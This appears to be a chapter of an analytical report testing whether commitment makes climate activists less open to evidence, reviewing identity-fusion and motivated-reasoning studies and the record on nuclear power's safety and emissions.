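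Climate activists could take either route. A night in a police cell might be a transformative experience, and some campaigners talk of humanity as one family. But fusion that comes from an ordeal may not last. Bautista, Fregenal and colleagues (2025), in *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever*, surveyed 22,826 people in Spain between 2017 and 2022. On a scale from 0 to 6, average fusion with the country rose from 2.31 in 2019 to 2.72 in 2020, when the Covid pandemic began, and fell to 2.21 by 2022. In Ukraine, fusion with the country and with democracy rose when the war started in 2022 and had dropped eight months later. Bautista and colleagues questioned different people each time, so they could not track changes in individuals. Still, the results suggest that a movement can't count on one dramatic season of protest to keep its members fused.

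### The devoted actor

The anthropologist Scott Atran defines a devoted actor as someone who holds a sacred value and is fused with a group that shares it. In *What Sustains Wars* (2025), he argues that devoted actors will keep fighting against terrible odds and turn down generous offers to stop. His examples include the Spartans at Thermopylae and Britain's refusal to negotiate with Hitler in May 1940, when its generals expected to rescue only a fraction of their army from Dunkirk. He concludes that the prospect of heavier losses will not deter devoted actors.

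These cases show what Atran has in mind, but they are weak evidence for his explanation. He picked famous examples of resistance, and he acknowledges that Britain may have refused a deal simply because nobody could rely on Germany to keep it. A better test is to measure both commitments in many people and see whether those who have both are unusually willing to make sacrifices. The test can be written as

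W = a + bF + cS + d(F × S),

where W is willingness to sacrifice, F is fusion and S is the strength of the sacred value. If d is zero, each commitment adds the same amount whether or not the person has the other one. If d is above zero, the combination has an effect of its own, as the devoted actor idea seems to require.

Martel and colleagues ran this test in six studies, three on gun rights and three on abortion, with moral conviction as a third predictor. Participants on both sides of each dispute rated their agreement with statements such as "I would sacrifice my life if it advanced my position on gun control". The table shows how much willingness rose, on a scale from 1 to 7, for each extra point on a predictor when the other two stayed the same. A dash means the effect was not statistically significant.

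| Study | Cause | People | Fusion | Sacred value | Moral conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guns | 291 | 0.18 | 0.08 | – |
| 2 | Guns | 108 | 0.37 | – | – |
| 3 | Guns | 113 | 0.14 (borderline) | – | – |
| 4 | Abortion | 275 | 0.29 | – | – |
| 5 | Abortion | 288 | 0.35 | – | 0.24 |
| 6 | Abortion (Spain) | 197 | 0.24 | – | – |

Fusion was the best predictor throughout, although it just missed significance in Study 3. When Martel and colleagues considered moral conviction and sacred values separately, moral conviction predicted willingness in all six studies and sacred values did in five, but both mostly added nothing once fusion was included. None of the interactions was significant in any study. In Study 1, for example, someone who scored three points higher than another person on both fusion and sacred values would score about 0.78 points higher on willingness (0.54 from fusion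 plus 0.24 from sacred values), with no further increase from the combination.

This counts against a special effect of the combination, though it doesn't settle the question. Researchers need far more people to detect an interaction than a simple effect, and two of these studies had barely a hundred participants. They were also ordinary people answering a questionnaire at home. Atran is mainly interested in people in the middle of a conflict, and Martel and colleagues accept that sacred values might matter more there.

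They also suggest that the fusion scale may simply be a better questionnaire. Its statements are positive and stirring ("I am one with my position on gun control"), while the sacred-value statements are about what a person would refuse to do. The statements used to measure willingness are stirring too, so people who like dramatic language may score high on both fusion and willingness. Swann and Gómez, who devised the theory, were co-authors, so it would be good for other teams to repeat the comparison.

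### How well fusion predicts sacrifice

The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Varmann, Kruse and colleagues (2023), *How identity fusion predicts extreme pro-group orientations*, which combined 90 studies of 36,880 people. The average correlation between fusion and extreme support for a group was about 0.50, which is strong by the standards of social psychology and means that fusion accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in people's answers.

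However, the results varied widely across studies, and over 90% of that variation was not due to chance. The only British study found a correlation of just 0.17. Varmann and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, which arises when studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Correcting for it lowered the average correlation to 0.46, but the correction is unreliable when results vary this much.

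Fusion's advantage over ordinary identification is less certain. The average correlation for identification was 0.37, but the gap between the two appeared only in published studies and was practically zero in unpublished ones. Varmann and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, using only the 30 studies that had measured both, and found that fusion was the stronger predictor whether or not the study had been published. Even so, the most widely used identification scale predicted extreme support about as well as the seven fusion statements did. Most climate studies have measured identification, so their results are probably a fair guide to who will make sacrifices, even though they can't show who is fused.

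The meta-analysis covered fusion with groups and individuals, but a climate activist might be fused with a value, such as protecting nature, more than with any organisation. Feigin and colleagues compared these kinds of fusion in Spain and Israel. People who were more fused with their country, a leader or a value were more willing to fight and die for it, but only stronger fusion with a country or leader was associated with greater approval of violence in its defence. In the Spanish sample, support for violence had a correlation of 0.29 with fusion with the country and a non-significant correlation of 0.08 with fusion with a value.

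So an activist who is fused with a value may make great personal sacrifices without wanting to hurt anyone. The studies mostly covered values such as religion, solidarity and freedom. In Israel, Feigin and colleagues left out environmentalism so that every option would relate to Israeli society. Average willingness to fight and die was very low (0.69 out of 6 for values in Spain), so the correlations describe differences among people who were mostly unwilling.

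### Fusion with humanity and donations to the climate

Reinhardt and Whitehouse are among the few researchers to have measured fusion in a climate study. They recruited people in the United States, Britain and South Africa, and kept 2,705 after attention and comprehension checks. Participants used the overlapping circles to show how fused they were with humanity. They then decided how much of a possible £10 lottery prize they would give to a climate charity.

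Among participants who answered before watching any campaign material, those with the lowest fusion score gave £2.08 on average and those with the highest gave £3.44, about 65% more. But the correlation was only 0.14, so fusion accounted for about 2% of the variation in donations. Education, religion and political orientation predicted even less.

The other participants first watched Ralph Regenvanu, the climate minister of Vanuatu, give one of four short speeches. He appealed to scientific evidence, the injustice of climate change, experiences that people everywhere share, or humanity's common ancestry. All four speeches increased fusion and donations. The ancestry speech increased fusion the most, as expected from the kinship route, but it did not raise more money than the others. If fusion were the main reason people donated, that speech should have raised the most. The extra fusion may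 have been too slight to matter, or the speeches may have worked in another way, such as by reminding people of the problem.

In an earlier British version of the experiment, participants also said whether the government should do more about climate change. Most said yes, whichever speech they had heard, and Reinhardt and Whitehouse concluded that such speeches were unlikely to change deeply held beliefs about policy. Giving away part of a prize is also a much smaller sacrifice than going to prison, and a person who feels at one with all humanity may feel no attachment to Extinction Rebellion.

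### Extinction Rebellion's supporters

Furlong and Vignoles surveyed 203 current or potential Extinction Rebellion activists in Britain for *Social identification in collective climate activism* (2021). Their results fit a chain in which moral conviction makes people angry, anger leads them to identify with the group, and identification leads them to take part. In a second chain, identifying with people all over the world goes with believing that one's own participation matters, which in turn goes with identifying with Extinction Rebellion. People who thought the group would succeed were more likely to say they would act, but no more likely to have done so already. Fear, guilt and hope made no significant difference.

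This is evidence that moral conviction matters to organised climate activists, but not of fusion, which Furlong and Vignoles didn't measure. They also inferred the causal chains from a single survey, so the causation could run the other way. For example, someone who joins a roadblock because a friend asked her to may come to identify with the group afterwards.

*Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions* (Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues, 2026) analysed survey answers from 1,375 of the 160,103 subscribers to Extinction Rebellion UK's mailing list, all of whom were invited to take part. The respondents' median age was 63. Of the respondents, 34% said the authorities had put them under surveillance, and 13% had been arrested.

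Atran's theory implies that arrests and fines should not deter devoted actors. The survey fits that prediction, since people with more experience of repression were more willing to break rules in future, for example by blocking roads. Experience of repression was the strongest predictor, ahead of how often people had protested before. Contempt for the authorities and anger at them were also associated with rule-breaking, while fear was associated with obeying the rules. Concern about the environment made no difference after accounting for the other factors, perhaps because nearly everyone on such a list is very concerned.

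But the same result would appear if police arrested the people most willing to break rules. The survey took place at one point in time, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Activists frightened away by an arrest may also have left the mailing list, which would make repression look like less of a deterrent than it is. And Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues asked about identification with the environmental movement, not about fusion or sacred values, so they could not tell how many respondents were devoted actors.

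How strongly people hold an identity may also matter less than what they think it requires. *Scientists as Activists* (Finnerty 2024) surveyed 329 scientists from 41 countries and found that those who thought science and activism go well together were more active. This belief predicted how active they were better than how strongly they identified as scientists. Many of them saw activism as part of a scientist's duty to speak up for the evidence, which is nearly the opposite of the attitude that premise 2 attributes to committed activists. The survey can't show whether they judged evidence on particular remedies any better than other activists did.

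### Who supports radical tactics

*Youth, personality and collective victimhood distinguish support for radical climate action* (Hornsey, Pearson and colleagues, 2026) found that, contrary to a common assumption, the Australians most willing to break the law for the climate were not those most convinced that the planet is in danger. The study surveyed 1,427 people who supported action on climate change, and contacted them again after six months and after a year. It asked how willing they were to take part in conventional protest, and how willing they were to break the law, use violence or support organisations that do.

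Only 56 people (3.9%) scored above the middle of the scale for willingness to take radical action, and 46% gave the lowest possible answer to every question on that scale. A quarter scored above the middle for conventional protest. The table compares the 56 with everyone else. All scales run from 1 to 7 unless marked otherwise.

| | Willing to act radically | Other supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 39.9 | 52.0 |
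| Belief in human-caused climate change | 5.50 | 6.14 |
| Moral conviction | 5.28 | 4.83 |
| Identification with people who share their view | 5.54 | 5.18 |
| Collective victimhood | 5.11 | 3.99 |
| Empathy for opponents | 4.23 | 3.75 |
| Warmth towards opponents (0–100) | 48.3 | 37.4 |

Collective victimhood, the belief that supporters of climate action have suffered more than its opponents, was the strongest predictor of radical intentions, even after Hornsey and colleagues controlled for 18 other factors across all three surveys. People were also more willing to act radically if they were younger, less conscientious, less convinced that humans cause climate change, or warmer towards climate change deniers and other opponents of action. Neither being left-wing nor believing that the movement could succeed made a difference.

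The 56 still held a firm belief, scoring 5.50 out of 7. They were also somewhat more likely than other supporters to see the issue as a moral one, although moral conviction predicted little once the other factors were included. But they clearly don't fit the picture of the radical as the most convinced believer who hates the other side. Some may be drawn to confrontation as much as to the cause, which would fit their youth and low conscientiousness. Somebody's support for roadblocks therefore doesn't show that she is unusually certain about the climate, let alone closed to evidence about it.

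These results call for some caution because, when very few people give a particular answer, a few careless participants can make up a large share of them. Careless people tend to answer near the middle of a scale, and the radicals scored nearer the middle than other people on belief and on warmth towards opponents. But Hornsey and colleagues removed anyone who failed an attention check, and carelessness would not explain why the radicals scored further from the middle on moral conviction and victimhood. Still, 56 people is a small sample from which to describe climate radicals in general.

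Hornsey and colleagues also say they would not expect their results to hold for members of organised groups such as Extinction Rebellion, where Furlong and Vignoles found that moral conviction and anger did matter. Hornsey and colleagues asked only one general question about identification, and suggest that fusion might have predicted radical action better. The picture of the convinced believer could therefore still be right for the few people who glue themselves to roads, even if it is wrong for the wider public who say they might.

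The repeated surveys also gave tentative evidence of how commitment grows. Among people who completed all three, when someone became more willing to protest by conventional means, their moral conviction, anger, identification and sense of victimhood tended to rise afterwards. Moral conviction and anger did not predict later increases in that willingness. If that is right, campaigning may produce strong commitments as well as attract people who already have them. Hornsey and colleagues found no such pattern for radical action, but so few people were willing to take it that they could hardly have detected one.

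### Do fused people handle evidence worse?

Nearly all of these studies measured what people would do for a cause, whereas Premise 2 is about whether commitment makes activists less open to evidence about remedies. A person may be ready to go to jail for the climate and still change her mind about nuclear power after reading a good report on it.

The closest evidence comes from party politics. In Spain, right-wing voters who were fused with their party were more likely to say they would share misinformation, whether or not it concerned a sacred value, according to PsyPost's *Neuroimaging study provides insight into misinformation sharing among politically devoted conservatives* (2023). Fact-checks did not significantly reduce sharing among either far-right or centre-right voters, so their failure can't be attributed to devotion. People may also share a dubious story without believing it,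 to annoy the other side or show loyalty to their own. *Moralization and extremism robustly amplify myside sharing* reports that people with moralised or extreme views similarly tend to share news that favours their side.

Evidence about belief itself comes from 130 Trump voters whom researchers followed from November 2020 to early 2024. Those who were more fused with Donald Trump at the start became more convinced over the next three years that he had won the 2020 election. This is close to what premise 2 describes, since a false factual belief grew stronger among the more committed. But Trump made the claim himself, and people fused with a leader have an obvious reason to take his word. Climate activists have no leader with comparable authority over what they believe about reactors or carbon prices.

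Other findings suggest that fused people don't simply ignore unwelcome facts. *The Misleading count* tested a label on social media posts that showed how many users had marked them as misleading. The label worked about as well on people who were fused with their party or its leader as on everyone else, and if anything slightly better. Varmann and colleagues note that Spaniards' average fusion with their country fell after bad news such as a corruption scandal in the royal family. However, Feigin and colleagues cite research in which fused people were more willing to deny that their group had done wrong.

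The theory doesn't clearly predict that fused activists will judge remedies badly. Fused people want to protect whatever they are fused with, and a false belief about which remedies work would make that harder. Someone fused with nature has good reason to find out whether a nuclear reactor would help it, but someone fused with an organisation that has fought reactors for forty years has more to lose by finding out. Researchers would therefore need to ask activists what they are fused with, as well as how strongly.

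Researchers could easily test premise 2 directly. They could measure fusion in several hundred climate activists and ask for their factual beliefs about a remedy, such as how many deaths nuclear power causes per unit of electricity. Half the activists would then read sound evidence that the remedy is better than most activists think, and the other half would read equally sound evidence of a drawback. If the premise is right, more fused activists should revise their beliefs less than others after reading unwelcome evidence, but just as much after reading welcome evidence. No one appears to have published such a test with climate activists.

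## How group identity affects the judgement of evidence

Critics often accuse climate activists of ignoring the science on remedies such as nuclear power. According to Premise 2, activists do this because of their commitment. Anyone defending that premise has to distinguish activists who reject the evidence from those who accept it but still oppose the remedy, and has to show that loyalty to a group can distort factual beliefs. Most experiments on this last question have tested members of the public, not activists.

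### Four reasons for opposing a remedy

Suppose a government agency reports that a planned underground store for nuclear waste is very unlikely to leak, and some nearby residents still oppose it. The table lists four reasons an opponent might have.

| Reason | What she might say | What could change her mind | Closed to evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She refuses the trade-off | "It may be safe, but nobody should leave such waste to later generations in return for cheap power." | Possibly nothing | No |
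| She weighs the same facts by different values | "The risk is as small as they say, but we would bear it and the cities would get the electricity." | A fairer deal | No |
| She distrusts the source | "That agency has misled us before." | The same finding from someone she trusts | Sometimes |
| She rejects the finding | "It will leak, whatever the studies show." | Nothing, however good the studies are | Yes |

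The easiest way to apply this fourfold test is to ask the opponent what she would think if the store were as safe as the agency says. If she would still oppose it, her opposition doesn't depend on the finding. People often have several reasons at once, so she may also be wrong about the finding. Baron and Spranca found that refusal and denial often go together, so a campaigner who thinks it wrong to leave waste to her grandchildren may also persuade herself that the store is bound to leak.

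Distrust is the hardest of the four to judge, because some sources deserve it. In 1970 the US Atomic Energy Commission picked an old salt mine near Lyons, Kansas, for the country's first permanent store of nuclear waste. State geologists objected, and the commission gave up the site within two years, after investigators found old oil and gas wells that could let water in. Kansans then had good reason, from experience, to doubt the commission's next assurance. Distrust becomes a failure of openness when it depends on the conclusion, as when someone trusts a scientist who agrees with her but would have dismissed him if he had disagreed.

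Opinion polls often blur these reasons because they ask only whether people support a policy. *A Survey Experiment on Climate Change Beliefs, Opinions, and Actions* (Giachini, Rossello and Ciambezi, 2026) shows how misleading that can be. The researchers gave 1,633 Italian adults three social media posts, either from the UN's climate science panel, from a group that plays down the risks of carbon dioxide, or about gender equality. They used a statistical model to separate changes in belief from other reactions, such as a wish to please the researchers. The sceptical posts lowered belief in human-caused climate change by 4.7 percentage points, but they also raised support for taxing fossil fuels, independently of what people believed. Someone who saw only the tax answers might have concluded that the posts had made people more convinced of climate change.

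### Identity-protective reasoning

Identity-protective reasoning means accepting or rejecting evidence based on how doing so would affect one's standing in a valued group. The law professor Dan Kahan, who has done most to develop the idea, argues that it can make sense for the individual. One voter's opinion about global warming has no noticeable effect on the climate, so being wrong does her no harm, but she may lose friends if she disagrees with them.

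Activists face different incentives from ordinary voters. A campaigner who comes out in favour of nuclear power may lose colleagues or even her job, so she risks more socially than a voter does. But her mistakes also matter more, because her organisation may help to block or promote a reactor.

In *Motivated Reasoning and Political Polarization in Opinions about Extreme Weather and Climate*, Bayes, Druckman and Molden (2026) contrast the goal of affirming a group identity with the goal of being accurate. They describe three ways the wish to belong can affect reasoning. People may look only for information that suits them, as when a campaigner reads only her own organisation's briefings. They may judge a study stronger when they like its conclusion. They may also work harder to find flaws in unwelcome evidence. Each of these can leave a person with a false belief even if she never decides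 to ignore the facts.

Unwelcome evidence rarely makes people more convinced of their original view. Bayes and colleagues conclude that people more often dismiss it. When a report favours a remedy they oppose, activists who are closed to evidence are therefore likely to keep their view rather than become more opposed.

### The same scientist with different conclusions

*Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011), by Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman, reports the best-known experiment on how values affect trust in experts. The researchers surveyed about 1,500 American adults and classified them by their values. Hierarchical individualists are comfortable with differences of rank and want the government to leave people alone. Egalitarian communitarians want more equality and more collective responsibility. Environmentalists tend to be on the egalitarian side, though very few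 people on that side are activists.

Participants imagined that a friend was planning to read a book to make up his mind about a disputed question. They saw the author's photograph, his academic record and an excerpt from the book. The author was a professor with degrees from leading universities and a member of the US National Academy of Sciences. Half of the participants read an excerpt arguing that the risk was high, and the other half read one arguing that it was low. The participants then said whether they considered the author a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. They did this for three topics: global warming, the burial of nuclear waste, and laws that let people carry concealed handguns.

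When the author called global warming a serious risk, hierarchical individualists were over 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarian communitarians to see him as an expert. When he said that the evidence was unsettled, the egalitarians were over 50 points less likely to do so. On handguns, the gap was about 60 points in each direction. On nuclear waste it was only roughly 20 to 30 points, but egalitarians again doubted the author more when he said that deep burial was safe.

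Kahan and colleagues also asked people what most expert scientists think, and compared the answers with reports by the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science. The council had reported that most experts agree the planet is warming. A large majority of egalitarian communitarians said the same, but only about a fifth of hierarchical individualists did. The council had also reported a worldwide consensus that deep burial is the best long-term option for nuclear waste. Just over a third of hierarchical individualists thought most experts agree that it is safe, compared with about a fifth of egalitarian communitarians. The council had found the evidence on handguns inconclusive, yet many people on both sides thought that most experts agreed with them.

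Each side was closer to the council on one topic and further from it on another. "The problem isn't that one side 'believes' science and another side 'distrusts' it," Kahan said in a statement quoted by UPI (2010). This helps the case for premise 2, because it suggests that people with egalitarian values also discount experts whose conclusions they dislike. But the nuclear waste result is weaker evidence than it first appears, because most hierarchical individualists also failed to see a consensus, and someone can accept that burial is the best option available without agreeing that it is safe.

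People may also know what the experts think and still disagree. Bayes and colleagues cite a study in which 72% of strong Republicans recognised that scientists believe humans are causing climate change, but only 36% believed it themselves. Those who knew about the consensus but disagreed with it were rejecting the finding or distrusting the scientists, so telling them about it again would probably not have changed their minds.

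### Good and bad news about warming

Kahan's experiment tested how people judged an expert, while the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and three neuroscientists measured how far people changed a factual estimate. In *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change* (Sunstein, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, 2016), they found that people who strongly believed in man-made climate change revised their estimates more after bad news about warming than after good news, while people with weak beliefs did the opposite. If both groups read the same mixture of news, their views could move further apart.

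*How do People Really Think about Climate Change?* (Sunstein, 2018) describes how researchers recruited 302 Americans online and graded their belief by asking whether climate change is man-made, whether they supported the Paris climate agreement and whether they were environmentalists. The researchers told participants that many scientists expected warming of up to 6°F and asked for their own estimates. They then asked half of the participants to imagine that prominent scientists had reassessed the evidence and now expected only 1 to 5°F, and the other half to imagine a new forecast of 7 to 11°F. In a second version, the researchers left out the initial 6°F figure.

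The size of each change is easier to interpret next to the distance between a group's first estimate and the new forecast. The table therefore also shows how much of that distance each group covered:

share of gap closed = change in estimate ÷ distance from first estimate to midpoint of new forecast.

The midpoints are 3°F for the good news and 9°F for the bad, on the assumption that the second version used the same forecasts.

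| Version | Belief | First estimate (°F) | Rise after bad news | Share of gap | Fall after good news | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With 6°F | Strong | 6.3 | nearly 2 | about 70% | 0.9 | 27% |
| With 6°F | Moderate | 5.9 | about 1.5 | 48% | about 1.5 | 52% |
| With 6°F | Weak | 3.6 | about 0 | about 0% | about 1 | over 100% |
| Without | Strong | 5.3 | 2.3 | 62% | 1.4 | 61% |
| Without | Moderate | 5.6 | 1.8 | 53% | 1.6 | 62% |
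| Without | Weak | 4.2 | 1.4 | 29% | 1.85 | over 100% |

In the first version, strong believers clearly gave more weight to bad news. They moved their estimate less than half as far for good news as for bad, even though the good news was further from it. The second version is less convincing. Sunstein counts it as a replication because strong believers again moved further on bad news (2.3°F against 1.4°F), but this time the bad news was also further from their estimate, and they closed about the same share of the gap for good and bad news. Weak believers still gave more weight to good news. These calculations use group averages, so they are rough, but they suggest that the result for strong believers is less secure than the result for weak ones.

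Sunstein offers two explanations for the asymmetry. One is that bad news confirms strong believers' concern, while good news suggests they were wrong to worry so much. He illustrates the other, which involves no motive, with an imaginary man called Joe, who gives warming of 5 degrees a 10% chance, 6 degrees a 30% chance and 7 degrees a 20% chance, with the rest spread thinly over other values. If asked for a single figure, Joe says 6. Suppose he then reads a report that doubles the weight he gives to 7 degrees. Seven now has a weight of 40 against 30 for 6, so he changes his answer to 7. A report that doubled the weight of 5 degrees would raise it only to 20, so he would still say 6. Joe treats both reports the same way, but only the bad news changes his answer.

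Strong believers may well resemble Joe, since scientists themselves have often forecast that surprisingly high warming is more likely than surprisingly low warming. Sunstein and colleagues took account of people's first estimates but did not ask how likely people thought other values were, so they couldn't rule out this possibility.

*How people update their beliefs about climate change* (Kube, Wullenkord and colleagues, 2023) is the closest follow-up. Kube and colleagues objected that Sunstein's team had tested only one belief and had given people invented information. Their two experiments, with 278 and 306 participants, used real scientific forecasts for 16 scenarios, such as floods and water shortages. Participants estimated the chance that each event would affect them, read the forecast and then gave a new estimate. Kube and colleagues had predicted that people would respond more to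 good news than to bad news, as they usually do when the news is about their own health or safety, but neither experiment showed this.

That result is evidence against a general preference for comforting news about the climate. It doesn't directly contradict Sunstein's result, because strong and weak believers can lean in opposite directions and cancel out in the average. Kube and colleagues also cite a study in which people of all political views revised their beliefs more when the evidence was further from what they had expected. The participants in all these studies were judging the danger or some other political fact, not a remedy.

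### Bias or honest distrust

James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019) that much of the evidence for motivated reasoning (reasoning towards a conclusion one wants to reach) would look the same if people were trying to be accurate but trusted different sources.

Alice and Beth each think there is a 20% chance that a waste site is safe, which is odds of 1 to 4. An agency then publishes a favourable report. Alice thinks such a report is four times as likely if the site is safe as if it is not. Using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, she multiplies her odds by four to get 4 to 4, or a 50% chance that the site is safe. Beth thinks the report is only 1.2 times as likely if the site is safe, so her odds become 1.2 to 4, or about 23%. Both have updated correctly, but Beth appears to have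 ignored the report.

The difference between them comes from what they think of the agency. Alice expects it to approve 80% of safe sites and 20% of unsafe ones, so she thinks approval is 4 times as likely for a safe site. Beth thinks it approves nearly everything, 96% of safe sites and 80% of unsafe ones, so for her the ratio is only 1.2. If the agency unexpectedly condemned the site, Alice's estimate that it is safe would fall from 20% to about 6% and Beth's to about 5%. Beth therefore responds much more to unfavourable news than to favourable news. In an experiment like Sunstein's she would look biased, even though she is consistently applying her view that the agency wants to build.

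Similar reasoning can explain Kahan's results. Suppose a woman is 95% sure that the planet is warming. She thinks there is an 80% chance that a professor with good credentials is reliable, that reliable scientists answer such questions correctly 90% of the time, and that unreliable ones are right half the time. If the professor says that the planet is warming, she should become about 87% confident that he is reliable. If he says that it isn't, her confidence should fall to about 53%. For someone who shares her other assumptions but is 95% sure that the planet is not warming, these two figures are swapped. If both of them call the professor an expert only when they are at least 60% confident that he is reliable, they will disagree about whether he is an expert, whichever answer he gives.

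Either of them could still be biased, because this takes their starting beliefs for granted. Few members of the public have good grounds for being 95% sure of anything about nuclear waste. Their friends may have persuaded them that the industry always lies, in which case group loyalty shaped their beliefs before the experiment began. For premise 2, it matters whether activists' distrust was earned, as it may have been in Kansas, or adopted from people they wanted to agree with. Researchers can't tell which from an experiment that measures only how activists react to one new report.

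### How to tell bias from distrust

One way to test for bias is to keep the evidence the same and change who presents it. If Beth distrusts only the agency, she should change her mind when an environmental group she trusts reaches the same conclusion. If she then starts to distrust the group too, bias becomes more likely, but not certain, since she may honestly take its surprising conclusion as a sign that it has become less careful.

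Researchers can partly avoid this difficulty by asking people to judge arguments, which they can do without relying on the author's word. Bayes and colleagues describe an experiment in which Americans read arguments for and against drilling for oil, some attributed to Democrats and others to Republicans. Supporters of both parties thought an argument was stronger when it was attributed to their own party. This result is harder to explain by honest distrust, although hurried readers may use the author's party as a clue to whether an argument leaves something out.

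Another approach is to ask people about their standards before they know the result. Alice could say in advance how often she expects the agency to approve safe and unsafe sites. If she gives the figures above but then stays at 20% after a favourable report, she has broken her own rule. There is also an arithmetical check. Before reading the report, Alice should expect a favourable one 32% of the time (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2). Her possible new estimates, weighted by how likely each report is, should average out at her present one:

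0.32 × 50% + 0.68 × 5.9% = 20%.

If she ignored favourable reports but accepted unfavourable ones, the average would be

0.32 × 20% + 0.68 × 5.9% = 10.4%.

She could then predict that reading the report would make her more opposed to the site on average, whatever the truth about it. An honest reasoner can't predict that about herself, because if she expected it, she would already have lowered her estimate. Beth passes this check even though she hardly responds to good news.

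The most direct approach is to change people's motives while keeping the evidence and its source the same. Toby Bolsen, Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook did this in 2014 with an American energy law. People tended to support the law when their own party endorsed it and to oppose it when the other party did, but the endorsements had less effect on participants whom the researchers had encouraged to form an accurate opinion. That encouragement would probably have made little difference if the partisans had merely trusted different politicians. It may have made participants read more carefully, though, so the result doesn't prove that those who weren't encouraged were protecting their identity.

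Experiments of this kind are still uncommon. Daniel Molden, Robin Bayes and Druckman argued in *A motivational systems approach to investigating opinions on climate change* (2022) that existing studies had not conclusively shown motivated reasoning about the climate, let alone which motives were involved. In their 2026 review, Bayes and colleagues accept that the wish to agree with one's party shapes opinions on climate change, but they ask for more direct tests of motives before anyone attributes a particular result to motivated reasoning. They also ask for studies that follow the same people over time.

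A study of activists would also need a scale that lets people move in both directions. In Giachini and colleagues' Italian sample, 42% of people gave the highest possible answer on whether climate change is real before they had read anything, so they couldn't show any response to evidence that supported their view. Activists would presumably give that answer even more often, so it would be better to ask them for a number they can revise up or down, such as the cost of a unit of nuclear electricity.

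Nobody can run these experiments on disputes that are decades old, but campaigners' records may contain some of the same clues. An organisation may have said in advance what evidence would change its position, and then either kept to that standard or changed it. It may also have applied different standards to the same source. Campaigners who quote the UN's climate panel as the authority on warming but dismiss what it publishes on nuclear power or carbon capture ought to be able to explain why it is reliable on one subject but not the other. They may have a good answer, since different experts write the panel's reports on climate physics and on ways to cut emissions.

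## Environmentalists and nuclear power

Nuclear power stations produce about a tenth of the world's electricity. Many of the organisations that campaign hardest against global warming have opposed them since the 1970s, so nuclear power is an important test of premise 2, that commitment makes activists less open to evidence about remedies.

### How opposition became part of environmentalism

Environmentalists did not oppose nuclear power at first. In the 1960s, Sierra Club president Will Siri and the photographer Ansel Adams, a board member, strongly supported it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Generation Atomic to Sierra Club*. Many conservationists preferred reactors to more dams in wild valleys.

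The society, whose members work in the nuclear field, thinks the club changed sides because its members confused nuclear energy with nuclear war, but that is probably only part of the explanation. In 1972 the club's board wanted Congress to repeal the law that capped the industry's liability for accidents, according to the Sierra Club's *Nuclear Power*. Another early policy asked operators to run some reactors at lower power until researchers had done enough safety research. These were practical demands, and there was some logic to the first, since builders could afford to accept full liability if their reactors were as safe as they claimed.

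The link between nuclear power and weapons was also real. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. No country had opened a permanent store for its most dangerous waste, and the American government had just given up on its plan to use a salt mine in Kansas.

Opponents then built a shared history through protest. In 1975 farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in south-west Germany, and the utility never built it. Two years later, police arrested more than 1,400 protesters at a reactor site in Seabrook, New Hampshire. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 brought in many more supporters, as did the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which spread fallout across Europe. Shared ordeals can lead to identity fusion, so some of these campaigners may have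 fused with the movement, but nobody measured it at the time.

The nuclear industry sometimes made public distrust worse. Soon after Chernobyl, the operators of a German reactor at Hamm-Uentrop tried to cover up a radioactive release there. In *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues (2026) count this among the reasons Germans lost trust, even though they campaign for nuclear power.

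Most people never cared as much about nuclear power as the protesters did. In *Nuclear Cognition*, the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank, reviews fifty years of research and describes a public that rarely thinks about the subject and takes its cues from political leaders. From the 1960s, leaders with egalitarian views turned against nuclear power, while those with hierarchical or individualist views supported it. Opponents also popularised the idea that some energy sources, such as rooftop solar panels, are small, simple and natural, and others are large, complex and unnatural. They put reactors, which don't burn anything, in the second group with coal.

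### Deaths and emissions per unit of electricity

The table shows estimated deaths from accidents and air pollution, and emissions over the whole life of a power station, including mining and construction. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. The death estimates come from Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* The emissions figures come from a United Nations study quoted in the Nuclear Industry Association's *Collaboration between nuclear and renewables key to accelerating net zero*.

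| Source | Deaths per TWh | Emissions (grams of CO₂ equivalent per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 25 | 753–1,095 |
| Gas | 3 | 403–513 |
| Wind | 0.04 | 7.8–21 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | 5.1–6.4 |
| Solar | 0.02 | 7.2–83 |

The nuclear death rate depends mainly on two accidents. Our World in Data assumes that Chernobyl killed 433 people and that the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan killed 2,314, nearly all of them because of the evacuation and not the radiation. Dividing by all the nuclear electricity generated from 1965 to 2021 gives

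(433 + 2,314) / 96,876 TWh = 0.03 deaths per TWh.

Opponents dispute the figure for Chernobyl. Greenpeace estimated in 2006 that the accident would eventually cause about 93,000 fatal cancers. That would raise nuclear power's death rate to about 1 per TWh, much higher than the rate for wind or solar but a third of the rate for gas and a twenty-fifth of the rate for coal. To match coal's rate, nuclear accidents would have had to kill about 2.4 million people. Nuclear power is therefore safer than fossil fuels even on its opponents' figures, but whether it is as safe as wind depends on which estimate of Chernobyl one accepts.

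The emissions figures are less settled. Renew Extra Weekly (2022) points out that the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, supplied some of the data for the UN study. The UN's climate panel gives a higher median of 12 grams for nuclear power, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Carbon Dioxide Emissions From Electricity*. *The greenhouse gas emissions of nuclear energy*, which examined a new European type of reactor, has estimates from about 17 to 35 grams. But even 35 grams is less than a tenth of the lowest figure for gas.

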